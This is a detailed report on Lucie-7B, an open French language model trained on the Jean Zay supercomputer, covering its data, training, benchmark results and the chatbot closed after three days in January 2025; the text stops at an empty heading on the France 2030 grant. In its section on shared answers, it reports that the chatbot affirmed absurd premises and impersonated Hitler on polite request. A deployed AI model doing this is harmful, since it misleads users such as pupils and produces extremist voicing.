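# Lucie, the open French language model trained on Jean Zay, and the failure of its public chatbot in January 2025

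## Linagora, OpenLLM-France and the Jean Zay supercomputer

Lucie-7B is an open language model that the French software company Linagora and the OpenLLM-France community trained in 2024 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. It has 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and its builders trained it on as much French text as English. On 23 January 2025, Linagora opened a public website, lucie.chat, where anyone could talk to a version of the model. Users gleefully shared its absurd answers, and Linagora closed the site on 25 January. People still disagree about whether the problem was a bad model or a badly prepared launch, and about how much public money supported the project.

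### The company and the community

Alexandre Zapolsky and Michel-Marie Maudet founded Linagora in 2000. The company makes open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. Its products include file storage and a tool that records and transcribes meetings. It had 160 employees in early 2025, according to its research director (Lorré, 2025, *Lucie 7B*).

In July 2023 Linagora and about twenty other companies and organisations started OpenLLM-France to build a "sovereign" language model, one that France or Europe could build, inspect and run without depending on foreign companies. The community meets mainly on the chat platform Discord, where it had more than 1,100 members by March 2025, though Lorré counted only 40 developers on its code pages. An even smaller group built Lucie. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter et al., 2025) has eight authors,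 five from Linagora, two from the computer science laboratory LORIA and one from CEA List, a digital technology institute of the French atomic energy commission.

The community's first models, called Claire, were adapted from existing models. The team built the original Claire, released in October 2023, by further training Falcon 7B, a model from Abu Dhabi, on French conversation from plays, literature and transcripts of real meetings. Another version started from a model by the Paris company Mistral AI. In *Paving the way to sovereign and open source AI*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, Maudet (2024) said that the first Claire took 1,000 GPU-hours on Jean Zay (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The model could follow who was speaking in a dialogue and imitate the hesitations of live speech, which is useful for a company that transcribes meetings.

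Lucie was a far larger undertaking, and it needed justifying because anyone could by then download and adapt a good model. Hunter (2025), a Linagora researcher, asked in *OpenLLM France* whether the world needed more models, and answered that adaptation cannot solve every problem. An adapted model inherits the biases of the original, whose makers have not disclosed their data. Researchers who only adapt models can study only the last steps of training, and the knowledge of how to do the rest stays with a few firms. The argument about bias holds only if the new model serves French speakers better than an adapted one would, but the arguments about research and know-how hold even for a mediocre model, provided that its makers publish how they built it.

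Unlike Lucie's developers, the team behind Vigogne, another French project on the same supercomputer, adapted existing models to French, including several of Meta's Llama family. The project description published by GENCI (2025), the public body that funds France's national supercomputers, acknowledges that general multilingual models already handle French effectively and only sometimes perform worse than models trained specifically on the language. Adaptation at that scale still required substantial computing time. Vigogne had 250,000 GPU-hours, a little under half of what Lucie eventually used.

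### How a text predictor becomes a chatbot

Pretraining comes first and takes nearly all the computing. A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hunter gives the example of "J'adore la chocolaterie", which splits into eight tokens, four of them for the last word: ch, ocol, ater, ie. Lucie's vocabulary holds about 65,000 tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, style and many facts because these help it predict the next word, but pretraining does not reward it for answering questions.

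Gouvert and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of France. A model tuned for conversation answers "Paris" and stops. The base model, which has only been pretrained, also produces "Paris" but then adds more questions about capital cities. That is a sensible continuation, because in ordinary text one quiz question often follows another.

Instruction tuning produces this second behaviour. The developers continue training the model on example requests paired with suitable answers, in a format that marks where each request ends and the reply begins. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different text. It learns the form of a conversation this way but gains little knowledge beyond what it learned in pretraining, and it can still give fluent but incorrect answers.

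Preference alignment usually follows. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the builders train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler method, skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Much of the caution and polish of commercial chatbots comes from this stage. Lucie had not been through it when its public chatbot launched, and two months later, in March 2025, Lorré still listed alignment as future work.

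### Three aims and a definition of openness

Gouvert and colleagues aimed to reduce the bias towards English, respect the rights attached to training data, and be fully open about the result.

On the first aim, Lorré cites Llama 3, which Meta pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, only 5% of them non-English. The worry covers history, politics, cooking and law as well as grammar, since a model trained mostly on American text may answer a French question with American assumptions. The second aim meant using openly accessible or openly licensed text as far as possible. It also meant honouring the opt-out in European copyright law, which lets rights holders forbid others to mine their work, as GENCI's *Lucie-7B* (2025) explains.

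These two aims conflict. Most recent French writing is under copyright, so a model meant to represent French culture had to learn much of it from texts that were free to use. Those texts are old books, which contain the prejudices of their time and errors from scanning software, and government documents, which Hunter (2024) rates as good but limited. Hunter warned while Lucie was in training that an open approach leads to a heavy bias towards certain types of data.

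The third aim had no agreed meaning when the project began. Many models that their makers call open are only "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the parameters but the training data and code stay private. On 28 October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software for nearly three decades, published a definition for AI. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the parameters and the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data. The developer must also supply "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

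Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, a developer who cannot legally share some of the training text may instead describe where it came from and how they selected and processed it. BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) called this a gap that someone would eventually have to fill. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, and that the definition makes full reproducibility possible without requiring it.

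OpenLLM-France had earlier proposed a stricter standard than the definition. At FOSDEM, eight months before the definition came out, Maudet presented a code of conduct that required all training data to be public, in a form that would let others retrain the model. Lucie falls slightly short of that standard, though by less than the usual open-weight release. According to GENCI, its builders describe one part of the corpus but do not redistribute it, for legal reasons. By March 2025, Lorré was describing the requirement as a complete list of datasets, plus the datasets themselves "when allowed", which is close to the Initiative's wording.

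### Who runs Jean Zay and who gets to use it

The French public authorities created GENCI in 2007 to equip the country's researchers with supercomputers. The state owns 49% of it, the atomic energy commission CEA and the research organisation CNRS own 20% each, the universities 10% and the computing institute Inria 1%. GENCI buys the machines and allocates time on them, and three national centres operate them. Jean Zay is at IDRIS, the CNRS computing centre in Orsay, south of Paris.

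Other language models were trained on Jean Zay before Lucie. The international BigScience project trained BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, there in 2022. CroissantLLM, a small model trained on equal amounts of French and English, followed in early 2024.

Time on Jean Zay is free for open research, and companies qualify if they publish their results (GENCI, 2025). Requests for more than 50,000 GPU-hours go through one of two yearly calls, where an expert committee judges them (GENCI, 2024). Smaller requests can come in at any time, and the director of the computing centre decides on them.

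Linagora received its hours by a different route, a "Grand Challenge". Since 2008, whenever GENCI has acquired a new supercomputer, it has let a few selected projects use up to the entire machine before formally accepting delivery from the manufacturer. The projects get computing on a scale they could rarely obtain otherwise, and GENCI finds out whether the equipment holds up under heavy load. *Le cahier des avancées scientifiques des supercalcultateurs* (2024), published by GENCI, says the projects are chosen for their scientific and social interest. Neither the selection nor the stress test assesses whether a finished product is ready for the public.

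A €40 million extension of Jean Zay in 2024, funded by the state investment programme France 2030, added 1,456 Nvidia H100 processors, then among the most powerful on the market for training AI. The extension was the occasion for thirteen Grand Challenges, which began in July and shared 3.7 million GPU-hours, according to GENCI's *Annual Report 2024*. Linagora took part alongside better-known AI firms such as Hugging Face and Owkin. GENCI's *New milestone for the French AI flagship, Jean Zay* (2024) gives the main goal of Linagora's project as supporting the generation of educational content, first in French and later in four other European languages, which was a narrower purpose than a general chatbot.

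Lucie was trained on 512 of the new processors, a little over a third of the total. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) gives the most exact count of the computing time used, 574,564 GPU-hours over about three months, or roughly 5% of what the extension can deliver in a year. The builders' earlier figures were lower, between 500,000 and 550,000. Running continuously, 512 processors would reach the 2026 total in 47 days, so the job occupied them for only about half of the three months.

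### The plan and the actual timetable

When Maudet presented the project in Brussels on 4 February 2024, he showed a slide saying that Lucie would be available in April. Linagora eventually carried out a much bigger project.

| | Plan of February 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 96 | 512 |
| Computing | 200,000 GPU-hours | 574,564 GPU-hours |
| Text collected | about 370 billion tokens, Italian still to be added | about 2.3 trillion tokens |
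| Release | April 2024 | January 2025 |

The April date was optimistic. Ninety-six processors need 87 days to deliver 200,000 GPU-hours, so even a run that started on the day of the talk would have ended around 1 May. The plan must also have assumed Jean Zay's older processors, because GENCI had not yet chosen a supplier for the extension. When it did, the CNRS expected the H100s to be fully available only in early summer. GPU-hours increased threefold, but the total computing grew by more than that because an H100 does considerably more work in an hour than the earlier chips. Waiting for the extension took most of a year and made a much larger model run possible.

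Gouvert and colleagues launched pretraining in August 2024, and the main run lasted from September to December. On 20 November, while the run was still in progress, GENCI announced that Linagora "has trained" Lucie and called the model multimodal, although it handles only text. In the same month, Hunter expected the question-answering version, Lucie-7B-Instruct, in mid-December. The chatbot, lucie.chat, opened to the public on 23 January, so the team had less than eight weeks after the main run, including Christmas, to finish the model, tune it for conversation and test it.

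## How Lucie-7B was built and how it scored

Most of what outsiders know about how Lucie was built comes from the team that built it. Gouvert and colleagues dated their paper January 2025 but posted it on 15 March, seven weeks after the chatbot had closed. The paper is good evidence of what the team did, since it lists the datasets, settings and scores. The team also published its code, most of its data and a saved copy of the model for every 25,000 training steps, so outsiders can check much of the account, though not all of it. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a rival French-English model, points out that nobody can easily confirm that developers trained even a fully open model on the data they list, because that would mean repeating the training run.

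The paper is weaker evidence of what the team intended, because they published it after the public had laughed at the chatbot. In it, Gouvert and colleagues call their models a first step towards more capable and better aligned ones. That may have been the plan all along, but the statement cannot show what Linagora expected in January. Slides that Hunter presented in November 2024 are more useful because they date from before the chatbot's release. They describe models to assist students of French, with instruction tuning for that use and tests of factuality, French and cultural norms.

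### The Lucie Training Dataset

The team collected about 2.3 trillion tokens of text, 40% of it French, and repeated some sources to reach 3.1 trillion. (The paper's figure captions give billions, but its tables show trillions.) English made up 33.2% of the final mix and French 32.4%, according to OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Lucie-7B*. The rest was program code (14.7%), German, Spanish and Italian text (17.3% combined), and passages paired with their translations (2.5%).

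The French share fell because most of the repeated data was in the other languages and code. The mix still included about a trillion French tokens. According to figures Lorré cites, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 750 billion tokens from all languages other than English combined, which is fewer than Lucie's French tokens alone.

Much of that French comes from books and newspapers in the public domain. Scanning software misreads worn type, runs newspaper columns together and leaves words broken at line ends. A model trained on such text learns to reproduce the errors, so the builders filtered the text. A common method is to discard pages to which a small language model assigns a very low probability. If that model was trained on modern French, this can also remove pages with archaic spelling.

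For recent French, the team relied heavily on web pages. Website owners can opt out of automated collection, usually through a small file called robots.txt, and the team removed sites that had done so to comply with the European copyright rule. This probably also excluded some of the best modern prose, because professional publishers are among those most likely to opt out.

The builders found copyrighted material in Persée, a collection of digitised French scholarly journals, and withheld it from the published dataset. Lucie falls short of Maudet's strict standard because of Persée.

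An outside assessment reaches much the same view of Lucie's openness. The European Open Source AI Index's *Lucie*, an entry in a public database supported by the Dutch Research Council, assesses the release category by category. The April 2026 version lists published weights, published and well-documented training code, a detailed model card and an approved open-source licence. Its reservations concern data. The contributors note that the documentation covers almost all the datasets in detail but that the team has not shared some of them, and they make the same point about the instruction-tuning data. Some of the entry's links are misplaced (the one for the base model's data leads to a tuned model), so the written comments are a better guide. GENCI goes further and says that Lucie complies with the Open Source Initiative's definition. The two judgments are compatible, since under that definition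 developers may describe text they cannot legally share.

The dataset contained very little mathematics, so it was poorly suited to training a model to do arithmetic. Its two dedicated mathematics sources were MathPile, a collection of mathematical papers, textbooks and web pages, and DM Mathematics, a large set of computer-generated exercises. Together they held about 14.6 billion of the dataset's 2,315 billion tokens, or 0.6%. The true share was higher, because encyclopedias and ordinary web pages also contain some mathematics.

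### Three phases of pretraining

Lucie has the same architecture as Meta's Llama 3.1, with slightly different dimensions. Its builders copied the published design but none of Meta's parameters, and trained Lucie's own parameters from random starting values.

One processor would have been too slow to train a model of this size, so the team split the work across the 512 H100 processors. Each group of 16 held one copy of the model, making 32 copies, each working on different text. After every step, the software combined what the copies had learned and updated them all. By the end of the main run, each step covered 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. The run took 753,851 steps.

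Two short phases followed, both on 128 processors. The first, context extension, lengthened the passage Lucie could handle at once from 4,096 tokens to 32,000. Models of this type encode a token's position by rotating the numbers that represent the token, and at long distances the rotations become hard to tell apart. The builders slowed the rotations and trained the model on longer passages until it could use them. They checked the result with a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model must retrieve a fact hidden in a long text.

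The second was annealing, in which developers train the model on high-quality text while gradually shrinking its adjustments to zero. GENCI describes the text for this phase as mainly mathematical.

After each phase the team measured the model on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems scored by the share answered correctly.

| Phase | Text | Longest passage | GSM8K afterwards (early 2025) |
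|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 3.1 trillion tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8.4% |
| Context extension | 5 billion tokens | 32,000 tokens | 6.7% |
| Annealing | 5 billion tokens | 32,000 tokens | 23.5% |

The dip after context extension is small, about 22 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Annealing more than tripled the score, and it took only about 13 hours, or roughly 1,700 GPU-hours, which is 0.3% of the computing spent on Lucie. Some of the gain may have come from the shrinking adjustments, which tend to improve a model whatever text it is trained on. Even so, the result suggests that Lucie's poor arithmetic was due in large part to the choice of data, and that the team could correct some of it with little computing. After annealing, the base model still failed three out of four problems that a schoolchild should be able to solve.

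### Three versions tuned for conversation

The builders produced three instruction-tuned versions of Lucie, and it is easy to credit one with the scores of another.

OpenLLM-France released the original Lucie-7B-Instruct with the base model. *Model Card for Lucie-7B-Instruct* describes the training examples as synthetic instructions produced by ChatGPT and Google's Gemma, plus a few handwritten prompts about Lucie and the OpenLLM community. There were about 325,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them in French. The team deleted synthetic replies in which the assistant introduced itself as ChatGPT, Gemma or Llama, so that Lucie would not identify itself as one of those models.

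This is in tension with Hunter's argument about the biases of adapted models, because a model that learns how to answer from ChatGPT's answers inherits some of ChatGPT's habits, even if its knowledge comes from elsewhere.

OpenLLM-France warns that the original version has not been trained to write code or "optimized for math". The warning is undated, so it is unclear whether users could have read it on the day the chatbot opened.

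The second version, Lucie-7B-Instruct-human-data, addresses the objection about ChatGPT by using examples that come from people. Volunteers wrote some of them in open campaigns, and others were made with templates that turn existing datasets into questions and answers. OpenLLM-France concedes in its *Model Card for Lucie-7B-Instruct-human-data* that this version performs less well than v1.1, and says its purpose is to show what developers can do without other companies' models.

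The third, Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1, replaced the original. It returned to mostly synthetic data, and only about 6% of its examples were French. The builders trained the same base model on several synthetic mixes. This version scored a little over 40% on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic, which was nearly 20 points above the base model and more than double the score of the next-best mix.

That comparison included the original mix, so its score must have been below about 22%, no better than the base model's score before any tuning. The European Open Source AI Index dates v1.1 to February 2025, after the chatbot had closed, so the higher score does not describe the model the public used. OpenLLM-France's current list of Lucie releases, *Lucie LLM*, includes v1.1 and the human-data version but not the original.

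Tuning seems to have been a small effort compared with pretraining. Gouvert and colleagues name one principal contributor to it, and none of the three versions went through preference alignment. An outside developer later tried preference alignment on v1.1, using direct preference optimisation with French examples, and posted the results on Hugging Face in March 2025 as *Lucie-7B-Instruct-DPO-v1.1*. The model improved mainly on one test of multi-step reasoning, and it scored only 2.3% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems. One attempt with one dataset is limited evidence, but it gives no reason to think that preference alignment alone would have taught Lucie to calculate.

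### Lucie against other models

In the builders' own tests from early 2025, the base model scored higher than BLOOM and CroissantLLM, the two earlier models trained on Jean Zay. Both were easy to beat, since BLOOM dates from 2022 and CroissantLLM is about a fifth of Lucie's size. Lucie was competitive with similar models in French, but overall it performed more like Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, than Llama 3.

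The makers of *Gaperon* published an outside check in October 2025. They have a competing model to promote, but they ran the same standard tests on every model, and their results agree with the builders'. These are average scores for base models, with five solved examples in each prompt:

| Model | Parameters | English tests | French tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie | 7 billion | 61.8 | 59.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 64.0 | 53.7 |
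| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 76.6 | 65.7 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 billion | 76.1 | 70.8 |
| EuroLLM | 9 billion | 74.0 | 71.8 |

Lucie scored nearly as well in French as in English, whereas both Llama models scored more than ten points lower in French. The balanced training text therefore had the effect Lucie's builders wanted. Llama 3.1 still scored higher than Lucie in French, even though Meta had focused heavily on English. This is presumably because much of what a model learns in one language carries over to another, and Meta trained on about five times as much text.

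One of the four components of Lucie's French average also inflates it, a set of only 178 yes-or-no questions on which Lucie beat Llama 3.1 by 17 points. Without that test, Llama 3.1's lead in French grows from 6 points to almost 14. The widest gap is in reading comprehension, where a model reads a short French passage and chooses among four answers. Lucie got 47% right and Llama 3.1 got 84%.

Nobody outside Meta can check whether test questions leaked into Llama's training text, which could make the comparison unfair to an open model. To measure how much such leakage can help, the *Gaperon* team deliberately trained a version of its own model on test questions. Its average score rose by 3 points with five examples in the prompt and by 8 points with none. Llama 3.1 led Lucie by 11 and 9 points under the same two conditions. Leakage might explain some of that lead, but it would have to be extensive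 to explain all of it.

By November 2025 GENCI was describing the tuned versions as comparable to other recent open-source models. That is fair if it means the weaker ones. In *Gaperon*'s tests, v1.1 scored about the same as Teuken, a German-led European model, and about 15 points below EuroLLM.

### French words and French knowledge

Nearly all of these French tests are translations of English ones. They measure whether a model can read and reason in French, but reveal little about its knowledge of France. A model could correctly answer every translated question from an American school science test without any knowledge of the Conseil d'État or French cooking. Yet concern about American assumptions was one of the main reasons for building Lucie. Machine translation also introduces stilted phrasing and errors, so a model can lose marks for reasons unrelated to its French.

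*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. The researchers selected French documents about these regions and had Google's Gemini write multiple-choice questions from them. Volunteers checked a quarter of the questions, and a second AI model screened the rest. The 3,132 questions they kept cover subjects such as farming, transport, traditions and regional speech. For models run locally, the researchers recorded which answer letter the model rated most probable instead of asking for a written reply, so conversational skill did not affect the score.

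Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1 averaged 55.5%, compared with 59.0% for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model (Instruct v0.3) and 67.7% for Llama 3.1. Lucie beat the Vigogne project's adaptation of Llama 2, a model of the same size, which averaged 49.4%. Claire-Mistral, Linagora's earlier adaptation of a Mistral model, also averaged 55.5%. Lucie did better than Claire-Mistral when the prompt contained no solved examples, but worse when it contained three.

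This is the most direct evidence on whether training from scratch gave Lucie a better grasp of France than adapting an existing model would have, and it shows no advantage. The OpenLLM France project supported the study, which is a reason for some caution about the high ranking of its newer model, Luciole, but hardly explains Lucie's mediocre result.

### Following instructions

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required format. *Gaperon* reports a score of 26.1% for v1.1, against 53.6% for EuroLLM and 72.5% for Llama 3.1, all in their tuned versions. It uses the better of each model's results with and without its conversation format, so a formatting mismatch is unlikely to explain Lucie's low score. The test is in English, however, and Lucie might have scored differently in French.

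In *COLE*, Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) at Université Laval in Québec tested 95 models on 23 French tasks, from judging the mood of film reviews to defining Québec expressions. Each prompt described the task but gave no solved examples. Lucie's base model scored 37.8%, the human-data version scored 35.4%, and v1.1 scored 29.2%, below the 31.2% the researchers got by picking answers at random.

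Lucie v1.1 and several stronger models, including a 20-billion-parameter one from OpenAI, probably finished below random because they often gave answers in a form the scoring program did not accept. v1.1's other scores show that it does understand some French. Even so, *COLE* ranks the human-data version above v1.1, the reverse of the builders' own ranking. The mix of examples that most improved Lucie's arithmetic did not make it better at carrying out an unfamiliar task in French.

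## The chatbot's three days online

On 3 January 2025, twenty days before the public could try Lucie, Linagora published a statement about the model's logo. The design drew on Marianne, the female figure who represents the French Republic, and on the American actress Scarlett Johansson. It showed Lucie in a blue, white and red shawl, "demonstrating her sovereign French personality", according to the statement, which CNN quoted in *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule* (Guy, 2025).

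Johansson had starred in *Lucy*, a Luc Besson film whose heroine develops extraordinary mental powers. In the Le Figaro article *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul*, Sugy (2025) explained that the name also referred to Lucy, the three-million-year-old fossil from Ethiopia. Later in 2025, Hunter gave a more sober derivation, from the Latin *lux*, because the project was meant to shed light on how developers build generative AI. These explanations suit two different products: a French alternative to ChatGPT, which was mostly what the public heard about in January, and a set of materials for people who study language models.

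### From launch to closure

Linagora opened lucie.chat on Thursday 23 January. It planned a one-month experiment, according to the city magazine Le Bonbon's *“Lucie,” the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025). The member of parliament Alexandre Sabatou likewise called it a first test phase in *Idéologisation de l'IA au détriment de la rationalité scientifique*, a written question to the education minister. But Linagora admitted two days after the launch that it had not told visitors what the model was bad at.

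The education ministry's account for teachers of French and classics, éduscol Lettres, then posted on X that the first version of Lucie was open to the public and should be adapted for education during 2025. Sugy thought this made people judge the errors more severely, since every pupil in France now seemed likely to be using the chatbot within months. The developers replied that the ministry was not yet a partner in the project, although the terms of Linagora's state funding did require it to concentrate on educational uses. Lorré dates the start of the education project to 21 January, only two days before the chatbot's launch. The ministry's post described the plan correctly, but a teacher could easily have read it as a recommendation of the chatbot as it stood.

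Users soon posted screenshots of Lucie's worst answers. One user joked that Donald Trump and the United States had reason to worry, and another thought Lucie was not even as good as the first versions of ChatGPT. Linagora closed the site on Saturday 25 January and published a statement that evening. After that, visitors could only sign up to test Lucie later.

The French press criticized the chatbot. *Article de presse*, a list of articles kept by the French free-software association April, includes a headline from the technology site 01net about the "catastrophic" French AI shutting down amid widespread mockery. The public broadcaster franceinfo mentioned factual errors and a lack of moderation in its headline.

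### The answers people shared

Journalists drew on a small number of examples. Guy and Le Bonbon report the same answers about cow's eggs, a goat and an arithmetic problem, and their wording of the egg answer matches. They were probably describing the same few screenshots, so one report does little to confirm the other. Sugy also reports an answer about cheese and the chatbot's impersonation of Adolf Hitler.

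Lucie answered 17 instead of 25 when asked to calculate 5 × (3+2). Overlooking the brackets gives 5 × 3 + 2, which is 17, but Lucie may have reached that answer another way. Sugy says that Lucie also got other very simple additions and multiplications wrong. It had no calculator to use, and in March Lorré still listed a connection to calculators as future work.

The GSM8K results suggest that Lucie would be poor at arithmetic, since the base model solved fewer than a quarter of those school math problems even after annealing. But most GSM8K problems take several steps, and a model fails a problem if it gets any step wrong, so the score doesn't directly measure how often Lucie would miscalculate a single short expression.

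Users also asked questions that had no true answer. Lucie described cow's eggs as "edible eggs produced by cows", also known as chicken's eggs, and as nutritious and rich in protein. It gave the square root of a goat as 1 and the weight of the holes in a gruyère as about 10 to 20 grams.

In each case a good answer would have pointed out the mistake in the question. A text predictor tends to accept the prompt's premise, because people who write about a thing's properties are usually writing about something that exists. Instruction tuning can teach a model to object if the examples include such questions. Most of the egg answer is true of hens' eggs. Lucie produced a stock description of eggs and applied it to the animal the user had named.

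In a parliamentary question, a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, accused the chatbot of spreading the idea that cows lay eggs, but a user had brought up cow's eggs and Lucie had accepted the premise. That is a lesser fault than volunteering the idea, but it still matters in a tool intended for schools. The people who asked about goats and cheese knew they were talking nonsense, whereas a pupil who has misunderstood a lesson asks the same kind of question in earnest, and a chatbot that accepts the premise confirms the misunderstanding.

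The Hitler impersonation was a different kind of failure, because Lucie did what the user wanted. Sugy reports that it would speak as Hitler if asked politely, but quotes none of its replies, so it is unclear whether users got propaganda or something closer to a harmless history exercise.

Developers can prevent such replies by placing a filter between the model and the user, or by training the model not to give them, usually through preference alignment, which Lucie had not had. In a talk in Grenoble, Hunter (2025) explained the purpose of this stage by comparing a language model to a child who has learned to swear by imitating its parents and still has to learn which behaviour is desirable. In the slides of another 2025 talk, Hunter also mentions the argument that some toxic text should stay in the pretraining data, because a model must have seen such material to recognise it when a user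 brings it up. That argument depends on later preference training, so it gives little reassurance about a chatbot released without any. The Hitler replies suggest that lucie.chat had no filter, or one that was easy to get past.

### What the screenshots can establish

These failures very likely happened. Linagora did not dispute the screenshots in the parts of its statement that the press quoted, and it conceded that Lucie's reasoning was unsatisfactory.

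The answers people shared don't show how often Lucie failed. People are more likely to share a ridiculous answer than a correct one, and many of them were trying to get ridiculous answers. Chatbots also usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a sensible reply once and a silly one the next time. Calculating a failure rate would require the site's logs, or at least a count of the questions users asked.

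The screenshots also don't show that Lucie was unusually bad for its size. None of the press reports describes anyone putting the same questions to other models with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2, which Lucie resembled in its overall test results, might well have described cow's eggs as real too. The user compared Lucie unfavourably with early ChatGPT, but OpenAI had put ChatGPT through preference alignment before release.

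Because Lucie is open, a researcher could still settle part of this. OpenLLM-France published the parameters of the original Lucie-7B-Instruct, and the model card explains how to run it on one's own computer. The researcher could ask Lucie and its rivals for 5 × (3+2) a few hundred times each and count the wrong answers.

A rerun would only approximate what visitors saw, because it is unknown which version lucie.chat ran. The best guess is the original Lucie-7B-Instruct, or something close to it. Linagora said that instruction tuning had been partial, which implies that there had been some, and the replies that users posted read like those of a tuned model. However, Le Bonbon also quotes Linagora describing it as a "raw model" with "minimal settings", and "raw model", taken literally, would mean the base model. Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1 is unlikely, since the European Open Source AI Index dates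 its release to February. Even if the guess is right, the site may have used hidden instructions or randomness settings that a rerun would not reproduce.

### Linagora's explanation

In its statement of 25 January, Linagora called Lucie an academic research project, intended to demonstrate that it was possible to develop generative AI as a digital commons. The company had known that the instruction tuning was only partial and had thought, "wrongly", that it could put the site online all the same. One purpose of doing so was to collect instruction data. Linagora regretted not having warned users of the model's limits, and said it had been carried away by its own enthusiasm. (The French sentence contains a grammatical error, which Sugy took as a sign of how hurriedly someone had written it.)

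The technical record supports the point about tuning. The original Lucie-7B-Instruct was tuned on about 325,000 examples, whereas Hunter told the Grenoble audience that this stage takes millions of examples, or even hundreds of millions. Two months after the launch, Lorré titled a slide "Instruction Tuning (the start…)". Hunter still labelled v1.1, the improved version, "light instruction".

The wish to collect data is believable too, because French examples for this stage of training are scarce. Hunter describes the available material as "even less open, even less French" than the text for pretraining. Paying people to write examples is expensive, so collecting questions from French speakers who use a public site would be an attractive alternative.

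The public launch was a poor way to get usable data, though. Visitors supply requests, but someone still has to write or select good replies, and people trying to get absurd answers send unrepresentative requests. OpenLLM-France's Discord community could have tried the model first. Its members would have asked fewer questions but known what they were testing.

According to Sugy, Linagora said Lucie was more limited than the big technology companies' English-speaking chatbots because it had access only to open data in French. As reported, this part of its defence is wrong, because a third of Lucie's pretraining text was English and the original instruction-tuned version learned largely from answers written by ChatGPT and Google's Gemma.

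Sugy was paraphrasing, so Linagora may have made a narrower claim, such as that good open text in French is hard to find. That would be fair. Hunter reports that when the team selected data for its next models, it ended up with about 500 billion tokens of French web text and 225 billion from other sources, almost all of the latter from scanned documents. But a shortage of French text would not explain why Lucie could not multiply, since multiplication is the same in every language and the builders had included very little mathematics in any of them.

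By its own account, Linagora knew before the launch that Lucie reasoned badly and was only partly tuned. It wrongly assumed that this would not matter to the public, or that the public would know. The only reason it gave for its haste was enthusiasm. The chatbot opened less than three weeks before the AI Action Summit that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February, and Linagora may have wanted something to show by then, but that is speculation.

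If a notice on the page had warned that Lucie could not do arithmetic, visitors might have found its answer of 17 less funny, and teachers would have known not to rely on the chatbot. A notice would not have stopped it from impersonating Hitler.

### After the closure

Maudet told Guy that the team would update the model, test it privately and then reopen it to the public. The update, v1.1, came quickly, but there is no comparable evidence of the private testing or the public reopening.

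In March 2025 Lorré listed an "open test platform" for community feedback as still to do, followed by reinforcement learning to improve the model. Later that year Hunter presented three new models, larger and smaller than Lucie and trained on 5 trillion tokens, but did not mention a public chatbot. OpenLLM France's website now offers these models, the Luciole family, for download alongside Lucie. The site is aimed at researchers, engineers and educators, and does not advertise a public chat service. The public relaunch that Maudet promised seems not to have happened, though there may have been an unpublicized private test.

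The team later addressed the main gaps in Lucie's training, including the missing stage, but in a different model, which they released to people who know how to install one. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1* describes two rounds of instruction tuning, the first with examples that include written-out reasoning and the second without, followed by preference alignment through direct preference optimisation. The examples cover mathematics and science as well as general conversation.

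Maudet later maintained that the release had been premature but had revealed a real demand. Two days of traffic are weak evidence for that, because the figures would barely distinguish visitors who wanted a French alternative to ChatGPT from those who wanted a laugh. Maudet has also said that people downloaded Lucie's training dataset ten times as often as the model itself. Download counts include automated and repeated downloads, so the ratio doesn't show how many people used each. But if it is even roughly right, Lucie attracted more interest as a source of training data for other people's models than as a model to talk to.

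## What the state contributed and the dispute over it

The French state's largest contribution to Lucie before the launch was probably computing time on Jean Zay, which GENCI gave Linagora free of charge through a Grand Challenge. Public researchers and computing staff also worked on the model. The state's only financial contribution was the France 2030 grant, which drew more attention in the press. The grant started in the same month as the main training run and mostly pays for later work.

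### Computing time and staff

Lucie used about 16% of the hours that thirteen Grand Challenges shared on the new part of Jean Zay, roughly twice the average share. GENCI did not bill for the hours, so they have no official price, but the extension's €40 million cost allows a rough estimate. Léobet and colleagues report that IDRIS uses its processors intensively for five or six years. Lucie used about 5% of one year's hours, so its share of the purchase price is between €330,000 and €400,000, excluding electricity and staff. Renting the same processors commercially would probably have cost considerably more.

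In a summary for GENCI's website, Lorré's team credits CNRS and IDRIS staff with supporting the training but doesn't say how much time they spent on it. Gouvert and colleagues also list the three co-authors from public laboratories as contributors to model training, so those researchers did more than advise.

Linagora had also planned for public researchers to evaluate Lucie. In a 2024 conference abstract, Maudet promised the model by June, after "transparent and independent evaluation" by teams from CNRS and Inria. The scores in the Lucie paper come from the builders' own tests. Even if the outside evaluation took place before January 2025, the chatbot Linagora opened that month still failed at multiplication.

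### The France 2030 grant

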